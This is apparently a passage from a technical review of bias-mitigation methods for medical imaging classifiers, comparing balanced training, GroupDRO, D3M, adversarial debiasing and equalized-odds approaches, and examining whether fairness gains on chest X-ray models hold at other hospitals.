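But their results also give a good reason for equal error rates. For "No Finding", a false positive is a sick patient whom the model labels healthy. At a fixed threshold, the model with standard training made this mistake more often for Black patients than for white patients, although neither AUROC nor calibration error differed significantly between the two groups. One likely reason is that 44% of Black patients' X-rays had the "No Finding" label, compared with 35% of white patients'. An imperfect but calibrated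 model tends to give higher "No Finding" scores to a group with more normal X-rays. That may be statistically reasonable, but it means a sick Black patient is more likely to go untreated than a sick white patient.

Choosing models by worst-group AUROC cannot reveal this problem, so Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues prefer equalized odds in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026). Lauren Oakden-Rayner co-authored both that paper and the 2022 comparison.

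*MEDFAIR* (Zong et al., 2022) suggests prioritizing equality between groups when patients compete for scarce resources, such as intensive-care beds, where one group's gain is another's loss. For diagnosis, it suggests prioritizing performance for the worst-served group.

### An independent benchmark

MEDFAIR is also the broadest check on the 2022 result. Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical datasets, including MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, skin photographs and brain scans. They compared eleven methods, including balanced training, and found that none was significantly better than standard training on worst-group AUROC, the AUROC gap or overall AUROC.

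This supports the conclusion that elaborate methods add little, but it also casts doubt on how much balancing itself helps. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller comparison. The median AUROC across 15 findings for the worst-served age group was 0.737 with balanced training and 0.731 without it.

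The MEDFAIR test ranks methods across all the datasets, so it could miss a method that works well against one cause of bias. Zong and colleagues similarly note that resampling, for example, addresses imbalance, but real datasets may also have wrong labels. SWAD, which ranked first for the worst-served group, averages a network's weights over many training steps and ignores groups. Its lead over standard training was not statistically significant.

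When Zong and colleagues selected among models with standard training by worst-group AUROC instead of overall performance, the worst-served group did significantly better, with no significant loss in overall AUROC. Zhang and colleagues had selected all their models this way, so even their standard baseline had this advantage. A new method can look better than it is if its developers choose its settings by worst-group AUROC but the baseline's by average performance.

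### Removing harmful training examples

Balanced training has done less well outside medicine. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh et al., 2024), which Ghassemi co-authored, introduced D3M (Data Debiasing with Datamodels). This method finds and removes the training examples that most hurt a model's performance on the groups it serves badly.

The method first estimates *τ<sub>g,i</sub>*, the effect of training example *i* on the model's performance in group *g*. It then combines these effects into one score for each example, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss *ℓ<sub>g</sub>*:

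$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\, \tau_{g,i}}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

If the loss is 1.0 in one group and 0.2 in another, the weights are about 0.69 and 0.31. A training example that lowers performance in the first group by 0.1 and raises it in the second by 0.1 gets a score of about −0.04. D3M removes examples with negative scores and retrains the model. It needs group labels only for a small validation set, whereas balanced training needs them for all the training data.

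Jain and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks with celebrity photographs (CelebA), on Waterbirds, and on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows percentage accuracy in the group where each method was least accurate. For balanced training, it shows the better of the two versions they tested.

| Task | Standard | Balanced | GroupDRO | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
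| CelebA, age | 56.7 | 75.6 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 45.9 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| Waterbirds | 57.9 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 87.2 |
| MultiNLI | 67.2 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 76.0 |

Performance for the worst-served group improved on all four tasks. D3M tied with balanced training on the first task and beat it on the other three, though by less than two points on two of them. On MultiNLI, both D3M and GroupDRO beat balanced training by a wide margin, so the finding that nothing beats balancing does not hold for every kind of data.

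These tasks have a known misleading pattern, such as a background that usually matches the bird, so examples that reinforce it are natural ones to remove. Chest X-rays may not have one dominant misleading pattern, and Jain and colleagues tested no medical data. But many of the examples with the worst scores had wrong labels, such as people labeled "young" and gray-haired whose hair was platinum blond. D3M might therefore help find the kind of label errors that the radiologist found by hand.

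### Newer methods that report smaller gaps

Some newer papers report medical methods with better results than those of 2022. *MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains models that combine several types of data, such as two kinds of eye scan. It strengthens the training signal when groups with below-average AUROC need more attention, and penalizes differences in AUROC between groups.

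MultiFair improved AUROC for the groups with the lowest scores. On a set of eye scans, the AUROC for Black patients, the lowest of three racial groups, was 0.832, compared with 0.824 for the best competing method. On CheXpert, the AUROC for men, which was slightly lower than for women, rose to 0.805 from 0.787. But the gaps in equalized odds were not consistently smaller than with other methods. Zubair and colleagues compared MultiFair with "balanced" methods that balance types of data, not groups of patients, so it remains unclear whether MultiFair would beat training balanced across patient groups.

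Kurian and colleagues aim at equalized odds directly. At each training step, their method finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It then adds a penalty if the first group's lowest-scoring sick patients do not score above the healthy patients in the batch, and a matching penalty for the second group's highest-scoring healthy patients. A model could avoid MeanMatch's penalty by giving everyone the same score, but to avoid these penalties it has to separate the sick from the healthy.

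They measure disparity by comparing the lowest and highest group rates:

$$\text{disparity} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\min_g \text{TPR}_g}{\max_g \text{TPR}_g} + \frac{\min_g \text{FPR}_g}{\max_g \text{FPR}_g}\right)$$

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and a disparity of 0 means both are equal across groups. On 82,282 images from MIMIC-CXR, the average disparity by age, race and sex fell from 0.254 to 0.127, while AUROC fell by only 0.007 from 0.749. An adversarial method also reduced the disparity, to 0.154, and lowered AUROC by 0.010.

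The heavy losses that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2022 came from closing the gap completely, whereas Kurian and colleagues halved it. Narrowing the gap may require only small losses even if closing it requires large ones, which could explain the apparent conflict between the two results. The later study also used different diagnoses and included only patients with at least one of them.

Kurian and colleagues did not compare their method with plain balanced training. The closest alternative they tested, FairBatch, adjusts the mix of groups during training and reached a disparity of 0.195. They also report only ratios between groups, not each group's own rates, so their figures don't show whether the worst-served group improved. If a model finds 60% of disease in one group and 80% in another, raising the first figure to 75% gives the same ratio as lowering the second to 64%. The small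 change in AUROC makes severe levelling down unlikely, but results could still have worsened for some patients at the threshold doctors would use.

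## Whether fairness gains hold on other data and at other hospitals

A hospital that buys a model will use it on patients who differ from those in the training data. Most of the tests described so far used the same source for training and testing, so they can't show whether a debiased model stays fair on data from another source. Ghassemi and her colleagues examined this problem in two large studies, one across many kinds of data and one across hospitals.

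### Four ways for the data to change

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical data, training more than 10,000 models. They studied subpopulation shift, a change in each group's share of the data between training and use. A group in this benchmark is usually a combination of an attribute and a correct answer, such as women with healthy lungs.

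They use Bayes' theorem to split a prediction into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

*y* is the answer. *x*<sub>core</sub> stands for the features that really indicate it, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and *a* stands for attributes such as the background. The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which Yang and colleagues assume stays the same. The second depends on how the attributes are distributed, and the third on how common each answer is. Distortions in the last two factors produce four basic types of shift, and real datasets often combine several.

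The last two columns of the table show how worst-group accuracy changed, compared with standard training, when the researchers balanced the data for only the last layer or only the rest of the network.

| Type of shift | Problem in the training data | Example | Last layer balanced | Rest balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one answer | Waterbirds mostly appear over water | +8.1 | −0.3 |
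| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare | The largest group in MIMIC-CXR is almost nine times the size of the smallest | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | One answer is rare | Few patients die in a dataset for predicting death from clinical notes | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Unseen attributes | Some attributes never appear | Objects appear in new settings at test time | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Similarly, the 20 algorithms consistently helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance, did little for attribute imbalance, and tended to do worse than standard training on unseen attributes. Retraining only the last layer, as Kirichenko advises, therefore works for only some shifts.

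Results also differed between the two main chest X-ray collections, where the task was to tell whether an X-ray shows any disease. On MIMIC-CXR, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.6%, and the best alternative reached 68.7%. On CheXpert, which also has class imbalance, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. The MIMIC-CXR result fits the 2022 comparison, in which no method beat balanced training on the same collection. However, the algorithms had no group labels in these tests, so methods such as GroupDRO balanced the classes (disease or no disease) instead of the groups.

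### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

A gain like the one on CheXpert can have a serious downside. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given kind that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across all kinds of prediction.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 X-rays, 100 are normal. Model A correctly labels 40% of the normal ones and 99% of the abnormal ones, while model B correctly labels 75% of each. If the groups are simply the normal and abnormal X-rays, worst-group accuracy rises from 40% with A to 75% with B. But A labels 49 X-rays normal, 40 of them correctly, whereas B labels 300 normal, only 75 of them correctly. A hospital relying on these labels would send home 225 sick patients using B, compared with 9 using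 A.

Developers who lack group labels can still choose models sensibly by comparing each model's accuracy on the class it gets wrong most often. When Yang and colleagues did this on six datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower than with the best possible choice, compared with 15 points lower when they chose by overall accuracy. This method doesn't prevent the loss of precision, so a hospital would need to check precision separately.

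### The multi-hospital study

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used six public X-ray collections to test whether models that are fair at one hospital remain fair at another.

| Collection | Location | Images | "No Finding" | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 14.9% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 12.1% |
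| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 2.5% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | – |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | 22.6% |

They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of four labels, four ways of grouping patients, six algorithms, 12 settings and three repeats. The labels were "No Finding", effusion (fluid around the lungs), pneumothorax and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They grouped patients by age, by sex, by race, and by sex and race together. The algorithms were standard training, balanced training, GroupDRO, two adversarial methods called DANN and CDANN, and a method that, like SWAD, averages the network's weights. DANN uses an adversary to remove group information from the embedding, and CDANN does this separately for patients with and without the label.

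The fairness gap in this study is the difference between two groups in how often the model misses disease. For effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly, this is measured by the false negative rate, the share of patients with the condition whom the model misses. For "No Finding", it is measured by the false positive rate, the share of sick patients whom the model calls healthy. With standard training, gaps between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 reached 30 percentage points.

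### Does demographic encoding cause the gap?

The researchers froze the network and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict the patient's age, sex or race group from the embeddings. They used the classifier's AUROC to measure how much the model had encoded about that attribute.

Models that encoded more demographic information also had larger performance gaps between subgroups. The correlation was 0.82 for "No Finding" and age, 0.81 for cardiomegaly and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex.

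These correlations are consistent with demographic shortcuts, but they don't prove that encoding causes the gaps. The models differed in training method and settings, and a setting that reduces encoding could also narrow the gap for another reason. Yang and colleagues did show that different disease rates don't fully explain the gaps. When they balanced the test set so that disease was equally common in each group, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained.

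Removing the encoding from a finished model is a more direct test. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) subtracted from the embeddings of six pretrained networks everything that a linear formula could predict from race. They then trained new classifiers on MIMIC-CXR. The AUROC gap among four racial groups hardly changed, going from 0.071 to 0.070. Sex could be predicted from the embeddings with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing it lowered performance by less than 0.001.

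This result is evidence against the idea that encoding race directly causes performance gaps, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. A nonlinear network could still identify race from the edited embeddings with an AUROC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also tested whether removing race information changed AUROC gaps, whereas the 2024 study measured how often models missed disease at a given threshold. A shortcut that lowers every score in a group by the same amount leaves that group's AUROC unchanged but makes the model miss more disease in that group.

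### Closing gaps at the training hospital

Debiasing worked on new images from MIMIC-CXR. For cardiomegaly, standard training left a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest patients, and some models trained with GroupDRO or DANN closed it with a similar AUROC. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for other labels and groupings, and when they used worst-group AUROC instead of overall AUROC.

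They also repeated the in-hospital experiment on eye and skin images. In 6,800 eye photographs, the rate of missed retinopathy differed by 43 points between patients aged 60 to 80 and those aged 18 to 40, and debiasing narrowed this gap with little loss of AUROC. In 32,259 skin images, the gaps were already under 2 points, so debiasing had little to correct.

This seems to contradict the 2022 finding that models reached equalized odds only by levelling down. Both studies trained the same type of network on MIMIC-CXR and tuned its settings by worst-group AUROC, but differed in several other ways.

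| | Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Yang and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Balanced training | Standard training |
| What had to be equal | True and false positive rates | One error rate |
| Groups compared | Three racial and ethnic groups | Two groups at a time |
| Models examined | Three methods at rising penalty strengths | The best trade-offs among 216 models for each label and grouping |
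| AUROC once the gap closed | Much lower | Similar |
| Calibration | Worse | Larger gaps between groups for "No Finding" |

Most of these differences favor the later study. It counts balanced training as a debiasing method, so any benefit from balancing is credited to debiasing. It equalizes one error rate, which is easier than equalizing two. The best of its 216 models may also have a small gap partly by chance.

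A steady AUROC also doesn't rule out levelling down. Suppose a model misses disease in 30% of sick young patients and 10% of sick old ones. Raising every young patient's score by the right amount would close the gap by finding more disease in young patients, but also cause more false alarms. Lowering every old patient's score could close the same gap by missing more disease in old patients. Neither change affects the AUROC within either group.

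The main text of the 2024 paper gives gaps and AUROCs for the debiased models, but not each group's error rate before and after debiasing, so it doesn't establish that the disadvantaged group's error rate fell. The researchers found that larger gaps in missed disease tend to go with larger gaps in false alarms, so the fairer models probably didn't just reduce one gap by widening the other.

Other measures did get worse. For "No Finding", models with smaller fairness gaps had larger calibration gaps, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Fairer models also had lower average precision. Both studies therefore found that equalizing error rates worsens calibration, and their results differ mainly on AUROC.

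### A theoretical limit on removing group information

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, offer a theoretical explanation for the 2022 result. They divide the features of an image into those caused by the disease and those related to the patient's group. If the group features help predict the label in the training data, removing them discards information that would also help on test data from the same source. If they don't help, a well-trained model already ignores them. Either way, removing group information can't improve performance on such test data.

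The proof assumes ideal training, and real networks often encode more information than the task requires. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) on CheXpert images after removing half of the women's positive cases. A classifier could predict the patient's group from the standard model's embeddings with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing much of this group information separately for sick and healthy patients cut the equalized odds gap from 0.10 to 0.02, while AUROC for edema fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. Calibration worsened here too, with the gap between groups rising from 0.01 to 0.07. These results support the 2024 finding that gaps can shrink with little loss of AUROC, although Parikh and colleagues had altered the data to create a large difference in disease rates.

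### What happened at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues tested the Boston models on the other five collections combined. Models with a higher overall AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher one on the combined data.

Fairness carried over to other hospitals much less reliably. For effusion, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would have worked. For pneumothorax, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of label and grouping, and positive but weaker than 0.5 in another 3. The results for race depend on a single outside hospital, because CheXpert is the only one of the five external datasets that records it.

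Yang and colleagues break down a gap at a new hospital as follows:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap}_{\text{home}} + \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

Here Δ<sub>1</sub> and Δ<sub>2</sub> are the changes in each group's error rate when the model moves to a new setting. A model that is equally accurate for both groups in its original setting can become unfair if the move raises one group's error rate more than the other's.

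This happened to a model that they trained on Stanford's CheXpert data, using standard training, to predict "No Finding". At Stanford, the false positive rates of women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points, so the model was more likely to label a sick woman healthy than a sick man. Debiasing at Stanford could hardly have prevented this, because there was almost no gap to close. The formula shows which group's performance fell more, but it doesn't explain the cause.

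### Choosing a model for a new hospital

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing the new hospital's data. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight selection rules that use only data from the training hospital. They first discarded models whose AUROC fell more than 5% below that of the best standard model. Then, for each of 42 combinations of external collection, label and grouping, they compared the gap of the model each rule chose with the smallest gap any model achieved.

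Models whose embeddings encoded the least information about the patient's group had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the training hospital (*P* = 9.6 × 10<sup>−94</sup> when the researchers measured encoding by accuracy, and 1.95 × 10<sup>−12</sup> by AUROC). Among the algorithms, DANN had the smallest average gap at other hospitals, and its gap was significantly smaller than that of standard training (*P* = 1.86 × 10<sup>−117</sup>).

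These *P* values make the advantage look more certain than it is. A rank-sum test on 42 results per rule could not produce a value below 10<sup>−25</sup>, even if one rule did better in every comparison. The tests appear to compare 1,000 bootstrap averages for each rule, and drawing more averages would make the *P* values smaller without any new data. The *P* values also don't measure the size of the benefit. In the MIT News article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton describes the adversarial models as only slightly fairer on new patients than those trained with methods such as GroupDRO.

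### When removing group information helps

The theory of Jones and colleagues suggests why fairness gains might transfer when a model encodes little group information. If a link between group and disease exists only in the training hospital's data, a model that does not use the link performs worse at that hospital but better elsewhere. They tested this with 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and eye scans, adding artificial biases to the training data and testing on unaltered data. Removing group information helped the disadvantaged group when the bias changed how its training images looked and the model could easily tell the groups apart. It helped little when the bias was in disease rates or labels. When the groups were hard to tell apart, it made performance worse for both. As in *Change is Hard*, the benefit depended on the kind of shift, which a hospital may not know in advance.

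Parikh and colleagues object to removing all group information, which is DANN's aim. A model without any such information must flag the same share of patients in every group. If 30% of old patients and 10% of young ones have a disease, their error rates must then add up to at least 20 points:

$$e_{\text{old}} + e_{\text{young}} \geq \lvert 0.30 - 0.10 \rvert = 0.20$$

Parikh and colleagues prefer to remove group information separately among sick and healthy patients, as CDANN does. They prove that if this removes all the group information, equalized odds still holds at a new hospital where disease rates differ but the disease looks the same.

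In the 2024 study, however, DANN transferred better than CDANN. One possible reason is that the hospitals differed in more than disease rates. Yang and colleagues also found significant differences in the images. Another possible reason is that neither method removes all the information it is meant to remove. On the CheXpert edema task, the strongest attempt by Parikh and colleagues to remove all group information still left enough to predict the group with an AUROC of 0.62. They suggest that earlier successes came from this incomplete removal, which discards excess information and keeps what the model needs. They did not test their models at a new hospital, so they have not shown that their preferred method would transfer better.

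*On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that training guided by human attention narrowed fairness gaps on outside X-ray data. But random guidance also narrowed the gaps while lowering performance, so a smaller gap alone does not show that the human guidance was useful.

### Testing on local patients

Haoran Zhang, joint first author of the 2024 study, told MIT News that hospitals should test outside models on their own data, and train models on that data when they have enough. The paper also recommends monitoring a model's results for each group once it is in use. It notes that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI models at the time.

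A hospital needs to test many patients to detect a gap like the one between women and men in the CheXpert example. If it checks 50 sick patients from one group and the model misses 10, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Even with 1,000 sick patients in each of two groups, the margin of error for the difference between their miss rates would be about 3.5 points, slightly more than the gap that appeared when the Stanford model moved to Boston.
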